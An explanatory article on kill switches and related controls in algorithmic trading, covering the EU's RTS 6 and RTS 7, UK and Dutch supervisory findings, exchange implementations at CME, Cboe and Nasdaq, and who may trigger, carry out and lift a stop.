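# Kill switches for algorithmic trading: the EU rules, the exchange systems and what they imply for AI agents

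## What does a kill switch do, and what does it leave undone?

In electronic trading, a kill switch cancels many or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. These orders, also called working, open or resting orders, are instructions to buy or sell that have reached a market but have not yet traded, so the firm can still withdraw them. Most kill switches also block new orders from the same firm. European Union law calls this control "kill functionality" and requires firms that trade by algorithm to have it. In the United States, exchanges including CME Group, Nasdaq and Cboe run kill switches in their own systems.

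EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention (European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), *Article 4 Definitions*). ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

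Kill switches drew public attention after August 2012, when a software malfunction cost the American trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Smaller faults of the same kind were common. For *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people and companies across the industry. Among those interviewed, every exchange and two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm.

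### The life of an order

Suppose a small trading company's algorithm generates an order to buy ten futures contracts (agreements to buy something later at a price fixed now). Until the order leaves the company's computers, only the company can stop it. Its software can reject the order as too large, or an employee can switch the algorithm off. The futures industry's trade body, FIA, encourages trading firms to build a kill switch into their own systems (*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards*, 2024). FIA wants the switch to be able to stop one trading system without stopping the others, and suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to use it.

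The company in the example is not a member of the exchange, so it has no right of its own to send orders there directly. It relies on direct electronic access (DEA), in which a member lets a client send orders under the member's trading code. The client's orders travel over the member's infrastructure or connecting systems in one form of DEA, called direct market access, and bypass them in the other, called sponsored access.

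Either way, the member is responsible for what happens under its code. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which practitioners call RTS 6, requires every order from a DEA client to pass checks that the member sets and the client cannot alter. The member must also be able to stop a client's order flow and suspend the client. Under sponsored access, orders do not pass through the member's own systems, so the member has to use controls run by the exchange or another supplier, but only the member has the right to set the limits.

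Next the order arrives at the trading venue, an exchange or similar system where orders from many parties meet. The venue can run checks and reject the order before it reaches the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. If the order passes and a seller is already waiting at an acceptable price, it trades immediately, before any kill switch can cancel it. Otherwise it rests in the order book, the venue's list of unexecuted orders. A kill switch can cancel it only while it rests there, which may be for microseconds or weeks. The client and the member can each withdraw the order, as can the venue under its own rules and, at some venues, the clearing firm.

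The clearing firm guarantees the company's trades to the clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller, and bears the loss if the company cannot pay. It may or may not be the member itself. Once the order has traded, the venue reports the trade to the firms involved through a data feed called the drop copy, and the trade moves on to clearing. The clearing firm cannot undo the trade. It has influence beforehand, because RTS 6 requires it to set trading and position limits for its clients and to monitor their positions as close to real time as possible.

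Four parties therefore have some power to stop an order, but each has only a partial view. The Chicago Fed found that some trading firms used several clearing firms and exchanges, so at times nobody in the chain could see their full exposure. Some exchanges sent drop copies within microseconds, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day. The power to stop orders is limited in the same way. A member that halts a DEA client halts only the orders under its own code, so any orders the client places through a second member continue.

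### Four controls that resemble a kill switch

Several other controls also stop orders. They differ in what remains live in the market afterwards.

| Control | What sets it off | Whom it affects | Orders already in the book | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | A person's decision or a preset limit | One participant, or part of its trading | Cancels most or all | Usually blocks them |
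| Pre-trade control | An order outside a set limit | The sender of that order | Normally leaves them alone | Blocks those outside the limit |
| Cancel on disconnect | A lost connection | One trading session | Cancels them | None can arrive until the session reconnects |
| Suspension of access | A decision by the venue, sometimes at another party's request | One member or trader | May leave them live | Blocks them |
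| Circuit breaker | A large, fast price move | Everyone trading the instrument | Stops or restricts trading against them | Refuses, restricts or queues them |

Pre-trade controls stop most problem orders day to day. RTS 6 requires price collars, which block orders outside set price limits, and caps on the value and volume of an order and on the number of messages a firm sends. ESMA expects firms to build these as "hard blocks" that a trader cannot override alone, and recommends softer warnings at lower thresholds. But an algorithm that sends thousands of ordinary-looking orders may pass the price and size checks every time, so RTS 6 adds a throttle. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The throttle is close to a kill switch, but the rule does not require firms to cancel orders already in the book.

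FIA regards the kill switch as a last resort and suggests that it may be redundant where the trading firm, the broker and the exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls. That condition is hard to meet. In the Chicago Fed's interviews, most of the firms that built their own trading systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time, and some clearing firms relied entirely on the exchange's checks. Controls have improved since 2012, but not enough to satisfy the condition. After a joint exercise with national regulators in 2024, ESMA concluded that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their implementation and governance were "often divergent and not always robust".

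With cancel on disconnect, the venue monitors a firm's connection and tries to cancel every order from that session if the connection drops unexpectedly. A faulty algorithm doesn't trigger it while the connection is working. In a serious network failure, though, the firm may be unable to reach any manual cancellation tool, which leaves cancel on disconnect as the only mechanical way to get its orders out of the market. FIA still wants it to be optional, because losing all their orders at a bad moment adds risk for some firms. If a DEA client loses its connection to the broker but the broker stays connected to the exchange, the client typically has to ask the broker to cancel its orders manually.

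A firm whose access has been suspended can still trade if its orders have not been cancelled. According to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, when a firm fails to correct disruptive behaviour promptly, the exchange's operations staff close its connection ports or block its range of internet addresses. The firm's existing orders stay active unless it has enabled cancel on disconnect, so other traders can still trade against them even though the firm can no longer send messages. EU law also distinguishes suspending access from cancelling orders. The venue rule, reproduced by the British regulator in the FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, lists suspension of access and kill functionality as separate items.

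A circuit breaker halts trading in an instrument in response to price moves, regardless of who caused them. According to FIA, longer halts typically follow a move of 5% or more from the previous settlement price and last a few minutes, while shorter pauses last a few seconds. The halt applies to every firm, including those that did nothing wrong. When it ends, a malfunctioning algorithm can resume trading unless someone has dealt with it. The circuit breaker won't trigger if a faulty algorithm spreads its trades thinly enough to avoid moving the price.

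### What cancellation cannot do

A kill switch has no effect on completed trades. Exchanges have procedures for trades at clearly erroneous prices, but FIA describes their aim as a marketplace "where all trades stand as executed". Where that is impossible, FIA prefers changing the price to cancelling the trade, since the other side may already have acted on its new position. The EU's venue rule, as the FCA reproduces it, also provides for cancelling or revoking transactions when the venue's trading system or its volatility controls malfunction, but this does not help a trader whose own software bought too much.

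The position therefore remains. If the algorithm bought 5,000 contracts before the stop, the firm still owns them afterwards and gains or loses money whenever the price moves. The firm has to trade to close the position, and most kill switches prevent it from trading. RTS 6 addresses this by requiring firms to have alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions.

A stop can increase risk. Many firms hedge, holding one position to offset the risk in another. Suppose a firm has just bought one contract and has an order in the book to sell a closely related one. The kill switch cancels the sell order along with the faulty ones and leaves the purchase unhedged. At CME, the firm cannot then send a new hedge through the blocked connection. CME Group's *Message Impact* lists new orders, replacements and even requests to cancel a single order among the messages that the exchange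 rejects during a kill. FIA notes that a kill switch may instead let through orders that reduce risk. This is difficult because whoever runs the switch has to know the firm's whole position to identify those orders, and the Chicago Fed's findings suggest that often nobody knows it.

Cancelling orders also leaves the algorithm running. Article 12 of RTS 6 defines kill functionality as the ability to cancel unexecuted orders immediately. Article 14 covers shutting down the algorithm separately, as part of the firm's business continuity arrangements. An algorithm designed to keep a buy and a sell order in the market at all times may replace both orders if someone cancels them without also shutting down the algorithm.

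Even where the switch blocks new orders, a few existing ones may remain. CME Group's *Kill Switch* says that a kill does not cancel orders resting in a market that is closed or within 30 seconds of opening, or mass quotes, which market makers use to post many prices at once. The switch blocks new orders in less than a second, but cancelling existing ones may take longer, and an order can presumably still trade until it is cancelled.

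### How much builds up before the stop

The position that a faulty algorithm leaves behind depends on how fast it trades and how long the stop takes:

position built up = trading rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop)

A hypothetical algorithm mistakenly buys $200,000 worth of contracts every second. An alert appears after 5 seconds, the longest delay that RTS 6 permits for real-time alerts. A member of staff takes 60 seconds to read it, work out what is happening and decide to stop the algorithm. The block then takes 1 second. By then the algorithm has been buying for 66 seconds, and the firm owns $13.2 million of contracts it did not want ($200,000 × 66).

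If the same firm had an automatic trigger that fired when the position reached $1 million, the algorithm would get there in 5 seconds and buy another $200,000 during the one-second block. The total would be $1.2 million, an eleventh of the earlier figure. Nearly all the difference comes from the human decision, during which the algorithm bought $12 million of contracts. In the first case, halving the time to decide would reduce the final position by $6 million, while making the block ten times faster would reduce it by $180,000.

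Nasdaq offers a real counterpart for shares. The firm sets a limit, and the exchange's system adds up the value of the firm's executions over the day. Once they exceed the limit, the system disables the firm's order ports and cancels its open orders. This is fast, but it can stop a healthy firm on a busy day, because heavy legitimate trading can reach the same total. FIA favours judgement and describes the kill switch as something to invoke only on "a qualitative decision". In the hypothetical case, a minute spent on that decision adds $12 million in unwanted contracts. Whether the minute is worth taking depends on how often the automatic trigger would fire by mistake and how much damage a mistaken stop would do.

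The calculation assumes that the algorithm only buys, that it does so at a constant rate, and that no orders are filled while awaiting cancellation. An algorithm that buys and sells in equal amounts may build up almost no position but lose a little on each round trip. The loss also depends on how much the price changes before the firm sells its $13.2 million of contracts. If the price falls by 1%, the firm loses $132,000, though in a calm market it might lose almost nothing.

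Slow faults can be as bad as fast ones. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect an out-of-control algorithm if it moved prices significantly, but not if it added to its positions slowly. An algorithm that buys only $2,000 a second and runs unnoticed for two hours accumulates $14.4 million, more than the fast one in the first example. In that case the firm needs a limit on its total position, or someone comparing its records with the drop copy, because a quicker switch would make no difference.

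### Triggering, carrying out and restarting

Stopping a trader involves three powers, which different parties can hold. Triggering means ordering the stop, which a person can do on the spot or by setting a limit in advance. Carrying out the stop means cancelling the trader's orders and blocking new ones. Restart authority is the right to let the trader resume trading.

A firm that cancels its own orders with its own software holds all three powers. The firm needs nobody's permission to use this firm-held stop, but the stop depends on the firm's systems, which may be what has failed. In a venue-held stop, the venue's systems cancel the orders, whoever gave the instruction, and different parties can hold different powers. According to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, a trading firm with the necessary permission, its clearing firm and CME's staff can each trigger a stop, which CME's systems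 carry out. The trading firm can see a stop imposed by its clearing firm but cannot lift it.

At the Cboe Futures Exchange, a trading firm or its clearing firm can activate the kill switch through a web portal and choose whether to cancel open orders, according to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*. Neither firm can reset the switch through the portal. To lift the block, they have to contact the exchange's trade desk or wait for it to lapse when the system restarts for the next trading segment.

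FIA recommends that a trader should never be able to override a kill switch that its broker has invoked. The two may well disagree about whether a fault is fixed, because the trader loses business every minute it is out of the market, while the broker, if it also clears the trades, has to pay when the trader cannot. If the trader could override the switch, the broker would need the trader's agreement to keep trading stopped.

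## What must a European trading firm be able to cancel, and who inside it decides?

In the EU, a firm that trades by algorithm must have its own kill switch, even if its broker, clearing firm or exchange can also cancel its orders. This duty comes from Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services and trading venues. RTS 6, which has applied since 3 January 2018, sets out the details. It is a regulation, so it binds firms directly, whereas each country would have had to write a directive into its own law. According to *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a study that draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021, policymakers chose a regulation to limit differences between countries with a reputation for welcoming innovation, such as Ireland and the Netherlands, and more sceptical ones, such as France and Italy.

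The rules don't apply only to specialist trading companies. In its supervisory briefing, ESMA (2026) notes that they also cover banks when their investment services involve algorithmic trading, and some exchange members that need no authorisation as investment firms.

### Any or all orders

Article 12(1) of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able, as an emergency measure, to immediately cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues it connects to. A firm that trades on six exchanges must be able to withdraw everything from all six, and also to withdraw one group of orders from one exchange while the rest of its business continues. The wording doesn't limit the duty to orders that an algorithm generated, so orders that a trader typed in by hand appear to count too.

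Under the second paragraph, unexecuted orders include those of individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. A broker must therefore be able to cancel its clients' orders, even if the clients made the trading decisions. At least one firm seems to have understood the duty differently. A senior manager interviewed for the British study said the firm had no kill switch as such because it did not deal on its own account. Article 12 makes no such exception for firms that fall under RTS 6.

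The duty covers only orders that the firm has already submitted to a trading venue. This matters for large orders, which firms often send in slices. An algorithm instructed to buy 100,000 shares may show the market only 500 at a time. ESMA calls the original instruction the parent order and the slices child orders. If a kill switch cancels only the child order now in the book, the rest of the parent order remains in the firm's own system, and the algorithm can still send the next slice.

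### Why the firm must know whose order it is

The third paragraph of Article 12 requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent to a venue. In recital 9, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Commission treats this knowledge as necessary for withdrawing orders effectively.

Suppose a broker has 4,000 orders in the market, 2,500 from its own market-making algorithm and 1,500 from forty clients, and the algorithm starts quoting wrong prices. If each order carries a tag that identifies its origin, the broker can cancel the 2,500 and leave the clients' orders in place. Without tags, it can either cancel all 4,000, harming clients whose orders were sound, or sort through them while the faulty ones trade. The person deciding will probably also hesitate longer if they know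 the only available stop will cancel forty clients' orders. In the earlier calculation, the time spent deciding accounted for nearly all of the unwanted position.

Firms that use high-frequency techniques must keep a fuller record. Immediately after submitting an order, they must store its details, including a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and keep the record for five years.

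A tag is only as precise as the firm's definition of a single algorithm, and firms define that differently. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, reported in *Algorithmic trading* (2021) that some firms equated an algorithm with a complete trading strategy, while others used the same algorithm in several strategies. A firm of the second type may be able to cancel all of an algorithm's orders but unable to withdraw one faulty strategy without disturbing the others. Germany's 2013 law on high-frequency trading, which inspired much of RTS 6, had led to a related problem. It required firms to tag their algorithms, and Coombs (2016), whose work the British interview study summarises, found in 15 interviews that firms commonly interpreted the tagging rules creatively and therefore inconsistently.

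In its 2026 briefing, ESMA tries to settle the matter by distinguishing algorithms from strategies. An algorithm sets features of individual orders, while a strategy is the decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective through one or more algorithms. ESMA wanted a common definition partly because supervisors struggle to identify which strategy caused disorderly trading when several algorithms are running at once. A firm that must choose which orders to cancel faces the same difficulty and has much less time to resolve it.

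### One decision, several switches

Latham & Watkins' *FCA Sets Expectations on Algorithmic Trading* (2018) says that firms had asked how far regulators expected them to go on several subjects, including kill functionality. A large firm typically has different systems for different markets, which it may have bought or inherited at different times, and joining them all would be expensive.

Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), which answers a question submitted before RTS 6 took effect, a firm should be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately with a single decision. It may combine procedures and switches in whatever way suits its systems. It does not have to integrate those systems so that a single button can cancel all orders in all asset classes, for its own trading and its clients'.

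The test therefore concerns authority more than software. Suppose a bank has separate systems for shares, bonds and futures. If the head of risk can order a full stop and three operators then press three switches at once, the arrangement fits ESMA's answer. But if each desk head has to agree before that desk's switch is used, the bank needs three decisions, and a single refusal would leave one system trading.

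ESMA's answer still doesn't settle what "immediate" means. RTS 6 sets a five-second deadline for alerts but none for cancellation. Phone calls to three operators may take a minute, which is hard to describe as immediate when an algorithm sends hundreds of orders a second. ESMA also suggests that a firm with a unified system could place a button at its highest level, with "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit the risk of market disorder. This presumably means that staff would normally stop one algorithm or desk before stopping the whole firm, although the firm must still be able to go straight to cancelling all its orders.

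In practice the kill switch takes different forms. Some people interviewed in Britain described a chain of human interventions, and others described a function built into the automated trading process. One specialist in algorithmic trading had seen the industry move towards having people intervene earlier, to avoid using the kill switch as a last resort.

### Who may use the switch

RTS 6 does not specify who must press the kill switch, so each firm can choose who may cancel all its orders. The regulation does require designated people for some other decisions. Senior management has to designate someone to authorise the deployment of an algorithm and someone to review material changes to the live trading environment. If a firm still wants to send an order that its pre-trade controls have blocked, the risk management function has to check the order and a designated individual has to authorise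 it.

This flexibility is defensible. The European Commission wanted firms' governance to reduce their dependence on any single person or unit, and if only one named officer could order a stop, nobody could order it when that officer was unreachable. A two-person trading company and an international bank would also need very different arrangements. The drawback is that even in a firm with a working switch, several people may each assume that someone else will use it.

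To prevent this, RTS 6 requires a written policy on using the kill functionality. The policy is part of the firm's business continuity arrangements, its plans for operating through a disruption or recovering from one. The plans must cover cases where staff, systems or office space are unavailable, and the firm must train staff to carry out the plans. RTS 6 does not specify what the policy should contain. To be much use in an emergency, the policy would have to set out who can order a stop, what evidence they need, how much they may cancel and whom they have to tell.

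Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and the risk management function, or another independent risk control function, to monitor its trading in real time. The trader usually understands the algorithm best, but may be reluctant to interrupt a profitable strategy or admit a mistake. The independent monitor must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. An outside company can do the independent monitoring on the same conditions.

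The monitoring system has five seconds to raise an alert, but the firm has no fixed deadline for responding to it. The firm needs a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible, including an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary. Under Article 16, the staff in charge of monitoring "shall initiate remedial action where necessary". This is the closest RTS 6 comes to requiring particular people to act, although initiating action may only mean calling someone who can use the switch. The recitals soften the duty further, saying that staff should act as soon as possible given a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure.

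Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the law and the venues' rules, must at all times have either direct access to the kill functionality or contact with the people who have it. A compliance officer without access can ask for a stop, but RTS 6 does not oblige the person holding the switch to agree. It does require risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge traders when algorithmic trading causes disorderly conditions or raises suspicions of market abuse. A firm's usage policy could let these staff order a stop, or it could leave the final decision to the trading desk.

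Regulators, trading venues, DEA providers, clearing members and clearing houses must at all times be able to reach the staff who monitor the firm's trading. The firm must periodically test its lines of communication, including contact outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. An exchange that notices a faulty algorithm can therefore call the firm, but the firm decides whether to use its own kill switch.

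RTS 6 also requires a firm to identify everyone with critical access rights to its IT systems, limit their number and monitor what they do. The power to cancel all of the firm's orders is presumably such a right. Giving it to more people makes it more likely that someone will be available to use it, but also increases the risk of a mistaken or malicious stop.

There is little evidence on how firms divide this power. The AFM read firms' self-assessments and found that at most proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, compliance staff either had direct access to the kill functionality or were in contact with colleagues who did. It added that having the functionality was not enough to comply with the article on compliance staff, which also requires them to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. The self-assessments show firms' arrangements on paper, which may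 differ from what they do in practice.

The British interviews suggest that someone with access to a kill switch may not understand the algorithms well enough to decide when to use it. One senior compliance professional said that very few people outside the trading desks and development teams could explain even in basic terms what each algorithm did. Another worried that compliance staff depended on what programmers told them and had no independent check. Several interviewees said that their firms had a kill switch, but the question of who could use it never came up. *Insights* suggests that the interviewees and their firms may never have needed the switch, either in live trading or in a simulation, or that concern for reputation may have kept people from talking about it.

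No public authority stands ready to act if the firm doesn't. According to the same study, supervisors lack the resources to examine firms' trading systems continuously, so RTS 6 relies on senior managers and internal control staff. The interviewer asked one regulator whether Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) might ever operate a kill switch itself. The regulator thought an authority could in theory see across exchanges and asset classes in a way no firm could, but doubted it would spot a problem quickly enough to react.

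### Stopping without causing disorder

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel its orders immediately. Article 14 requires it to be able to shut down its algorithm or trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions. These duties rarely conflict in a busy market, because other firms' orders fill the gap. They are harder to reconcile for a firm that supplies a large share of the buy and sell orders in a thinly traded security. If that firm cancels all its orders at once, the next seller may find buyers only at a much lower price.

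The firm has to weigh that damage against the damage the faulty algorithm is doing. An algorithm that is losing money slowly might justify a staged exit, first from the affected securities and then from the rest. Waiting for an orderly exit makes little sense if the algorithm is flooding the market with wrong prices, because it is already causing disorder. Under RTS 6, a firm must have a testing method in place before it deploys an algorithm. The method must ensure that the algorithm keeps working effectively in stressed markets and that staff can switch it off in those conditions if necessary.

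Once a year the firm must stress-test its controls, including the kill functionality. The tests use twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months, and twice its highest trading volume over the same period. A firm that peaked at 50,000 messages a second would test at 100,000. This is sensible for a kill switch because a runaway algorithm may produce far more orders than usual just when staff want to cancel them. But the tests must not disturb the firm's live systems, so a successful test leaves some doubt about how the switch would perform against real exchanges. Every year the firm must also review and test its business continuity arrangements, which include the usage policy and the procedure for shutting down algorithms.

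The cap on messages to the exchange that RTS 6 requires could slow the kill switch down, because it applies to cancellations as well as new orders. If a firm has 20,000 open orders and a cap of 1,000 messages a second, cancelling the orders one at a time within the cap takes 20 seconds. RTS 6 has no explicit exception for emergencies, so the firm has to account for this delay when it designs the switch. For example, it could use a command that cancels many orders with one message, if the venue offers one.

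RTS 6 contains few rules on restarting an algorithm. A designated member of staff must lift the throttle on repeated executions, but Article 12 has no equivalent rule for the kill function. Business continuity arrangements must ensure that trading resumes in a timely way where appropriate, but RTS 6 does not require a second opinion before trading resumes after a kill. A trader who wrongly believes that the fault is gone could restart the algorithm unless the firm's own policy prevents it.

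### Stopping clients

A broker that offers DEA must be able to stop algorithms that it neither wrote nor operates. RTS 6 applies to the broker even if it does no algorithmic trading itself, because its clients may use the connection to trade algorithmically.

The provider's systems must automatically block or cancel orders from anyone who sends algorithmic orders without authorisation to use DEA, orders in instruments the client may not trade, and orders that breach the provider's risk thresholds. The provider also has general powers to halt a client's order flow and suspend the client. It may suspend or withdraw the service whenever it is not satisfied that continued access would be consistent with its rules on fair and orderly trading and market integrity. This standard is easy to meet, because the provider does not have to show that the client has broken a rule. RTS 6 also gives the client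 no right to a hearing before the provider acts.

Halting the flow stops new orders but leaves the client's existing orders in the book. The provider needs the kill functionality of Article 12 to cancel those, and the article expressly covers client orders. To identify which orders to cancel, the provider must assign a unique identification code to each client and to the client's trading desks and traders.

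A provider may also allow its client to pass the access on to the client's own customers, which is called sub-delegation. The provider must then be able to tell the customers' order flows apart, but it does not have to know who the customers are. It can stop one customer's orders while the others continue, but it may have to ask its client whose algorithm it stopped and what went wrong.

Responsibility overlaps in a similar way. According to the ESMA briefing, a client that is itself an authorised investment firm must comply with the algorithmic trading rules directly, but the provider must still ensure that it does. If the client is not an investment firm subject to MiFID II, the provider alone is responsible. An authorised client and its provider may therefore both have to be able to cancel the same order. This is useful if one firm's systems fail, as long as neither firm waits for the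 other to act.

### Stopping algorithms that someone else supplies

Many firms buy or rent their trading software. A firm that does so remains fully responsible under RTS 6 and must know enough about the product to comply. The regulation does not specify whether the firm itself must be able to turn off a supplier's algorithm.

Under ESMA's 2026 briefing, an outsourcing arrangement should give the firm the unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend or terminate algorithmic trading where necessary, without depending on the supplier's consent or intervention. A contract that obliged the supplier to stop an algorithm within five minutes of a phone call would fall short, even if the supplier always answered promptly. The firm would need its own control, perhaps an administrator's switch in the supplier's software or a block at the point where orders leave the firm's network.

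The briefing lets firms rely more on suppliers in other respects. A firm that cannot meet a technical requirement itself because it lacks direct control over a third-party system may obtain a contractual commitment that the system complies. The passage on suspension does not allow this. ESMA does not explain the difference, but there is a practical reason for it. A firm can take several weeks to check whether a supplier has tested its software properly, but a supplier's failure to act in an emergency becomes obvious only after the loss has happened.

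ESMA also defines a material change as any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile or compliance of an algorithm, trading system or strategy. Its examples include changes to kill switch logic, thresholds and alert triggers. Firms must approve each material change, record it and its time, and test again afterwards. For the examples on its list, however, ESMA says only that it is good practice to consider retesting.

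Suppose an automatic stop fires when a position reaches €1 million, and heavy but legitimate trading keeps setting it off. A trader might want to raise the limit to €10 million for the afternoon. Under ESMA's approach, this is a change to the firm's risk controls, which calls for approval and a record and may call for new tests. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, a limit that rises by 5% every month is about 80% higher after a year.

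The briefing is non-binding, and ESMA did not attach the "comply or explain" mechanism, under which regulators or firms have to give reasons for departing from its guidance. ESMA (2026) described it on publication as a tool for bringing national supervisors' practices closer together. It will still matter to firms if their own supervisor adopts it. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, announced in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that it would build the recommendations into its supervision. It also said it would request validation reports, in which firms record their annual self-assessments, from a number of investment firms and banks later in the year. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the Central Bank of Ireland drew firms' attention to the guidance.

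### The United Kingdom

Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. Article 12 of the British version has the same wording as the one the European Commission adopted in 2016, so British firms have the same duty.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, goes further on who decides. In a supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, the PRA (2018) expects a firm's governance framework to assign ownership of the kill-switch controls. It also expects the firm's management body to identify a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and to include that role in the manager's formal statement of responsibilities. The owner of the controls has to answer for whether the switch works and whether the right people can use it, but need not be the person who presses it.

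The PRA also fills most of the gap that RTS 6 leaves on restarting. A firm's written procedure should describe how it stops and restarts algorithmic trading, who has authority to restart it, and what to consider in each decision. The controls should require manual intervention before trading resumes, so an automatic stop should not lift when the alarm clears. The firm should also check periodically that the controls work as intended, including how fast they take effect. RTS 6 requires annual tests but does not explicitly require firms to measure the speed of the kill switch.

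The PRA defines kill-switch controls a little differently from EU law, as manual and automated controls that stop trading or prevent a user's access. The definition doesn't include cancelling existing orders, but the PRA expects the firm to specify what will happen to them when someone activates the controls. If the firm also falls under RTS 6, that plan has to work alongside the ability to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. The PRA's expectations also cover some trading outside the regulated markets, such as spot currency trading.

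These expectations apply to firms the PRA supervises. Many specialist trading firms are supervised only by the FCA, which has looked at their controls more recently. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms of different sizes, which trade with their own money. The FCA read their latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, requested data, and held meetings to follow up particular points.

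All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and the weaknesses the FCA found had more to do with people. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some compliance staff had little oversight of those controls and understood them poorly. Most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some inventories did not specify who was approved to operate each one. If an algorithm goes wrong at a firm like that, staff may lose time finding out whom to call.

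The FCA set out to establish whether firms had addressed each aspect of RTS 6, including the kill functionality, but its published observations contain no finding on kill switches. The review is good evidence that responsibility for controls was unclear at some firms, but it does not show whether any of the ten could have cancelled all their orders at once. The FCA also gave each firm individual feedback, which it did not publish. In response to a freedom of information request, it disclosed that it had used attestations with two of the ten. An attestation is a formal confirmation that a firm is making the necessary progress. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator had made no further data requests since the review.

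### What the Dutch regulator has examined

The Netherlands has many algorithmic trading firms, and its regulator, the AFM, has published more than most about their self-assessments. The AFM's *2019 Analysis* listed kill functionality among the topics it examined but gave no result for it. The AFM's suggested template asked firms to grade their own compliance with each article, including Article 12, as good, pass, insufficient or not applicable. A firm's own grade of "good" is weak evidence about its kill switch unless someone has watched the switch work.

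The following year the AFM inspected a small number of firms more closely, averaging five interviews per firm. Its 2021 report lists failures of the kill functionality among real examples of controls that had not worked, but describes no particular case. The observations from the inspections cover governance, outsourcing, the development and testing of algorithms, market abuse and IT security, but not how firms' kill switches performed.

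Since April 2026, the AFM has not required firms to cover Article 14 of RTS 6 in their annual self-assessments, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on IT risks in the financial sector, already covers business continuity. ESMA's briefing had called for self-assessments that go through all the relevant articles of RTS 6. Article 14 requires a policy on using the kill switch, so a Dutch firm must still have written rules on when and how to use it, but it can leave them out of its self-assessment.

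## When may a European venue cancel a firm's orders itself?

A firm's kill switch may fail along with the rest of its systems, or the firm may not notice that its algorithm has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 7, requires trading venues to have kill functionality as well. It covers exchanges and other multilateral trading systems where firms submit orders electronically and a computer matches them. It does not cover markets where brokers arrange trades by voice.

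### The three cases in Article 18

Article 18 of RTS 7 requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three cases:

- The member asks the venue to cancel them because it is technically unable to delete them itself.
- The order book contains erroneous duplicated orders.
- The market operator (the company that runs the venue) or the competent authority (the national regulator) has initiated a suspension.

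When a member asks the venue for help cancelling its orders, the member makes the decision and the venue only carries it out. A client with sponsored access can also ask the venue, since its orders bypass the member's systems. RTS 7 gives no such right to a client with direct market access, which has to go through the member.

A venue can cancel erroneous duplicate orders without a request. Suppose a firm's software sends an order to buy 200 shares, misses the confirmation and sends the same order 50 more times. The venue can cancel the 50 copies and leave the original. But a firm may have good reasons for placing several identical orders, so the venue has to find out whether the copies are a mistake. This rule wouldn't cover 50 different orders at absurd prices, because none of them is a duplicate.

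Article 18 lists what a venue must be able to do, but does not forbid it from cancelling orders in other situations under its own rules. A recital describes cancellation more broadly, as an emergency measure for when "unexpected circumstances arise".

### How suspension widens the venue's power

Article 18 also requires a venue to be able to suspend a member's or a single trader's access to the trading system. The venue may do this on its own initiative or at the request of the member, a clearing member, the regulator or, if the clearing house's rules provide for it, the clearing house.

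RTS 7 requires each venue to set conditions for using its system, along with criteria and procedures for penalising members that break them. The penalties must include suspension. RTS 7 doesn't list the grounds for suspending a member, so each venue largely sets its own, and any of them can lead to the cancellation of the member's orders.

Suppose an algorithm places 600 orders at 600 different wrong prices. None are duplicates, and the firm is technically able to delete them, but its staff insist that nothing is wrong. The venue can still suspend the firm for disrupting the market and then cancel all 600 orders. Article 18 sets no waiting period between suspension and cancellation, and does not require the venue to obtain the firm's consent or hear its side first.

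The venue may well spot a problem before the firm does. RTS 7 requires it to monitor orders in real time, both for each member and across all members, and to generate alerts within five seconds.

It is unclear whether Article 18 requires a venue to be able to cancel a trading firm's orders when it suspends the firm at the request of its clearing firm. The requirement covers suspensions "initiated" by the market operator or the regulator. The venue arguably initiates the suspension because it takes the decision, but the clearing firm could also be said to initiate it by asking. This matters to the clearing firm because it guarantees any trade that results from an order left in the book.

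### What venues must require and publish

A venue must have a policy on its members' obligation to operate their own kill functionality, and its conditions for using its system must cover how members use that functionality. Once a year it must make a risk-based assessment of whether members meet those conditions. A member that doesn't meet them can lose its access or membership. The venue therefore has some responsibility for checking a control that would otherwise be left to the firm and its regulator.

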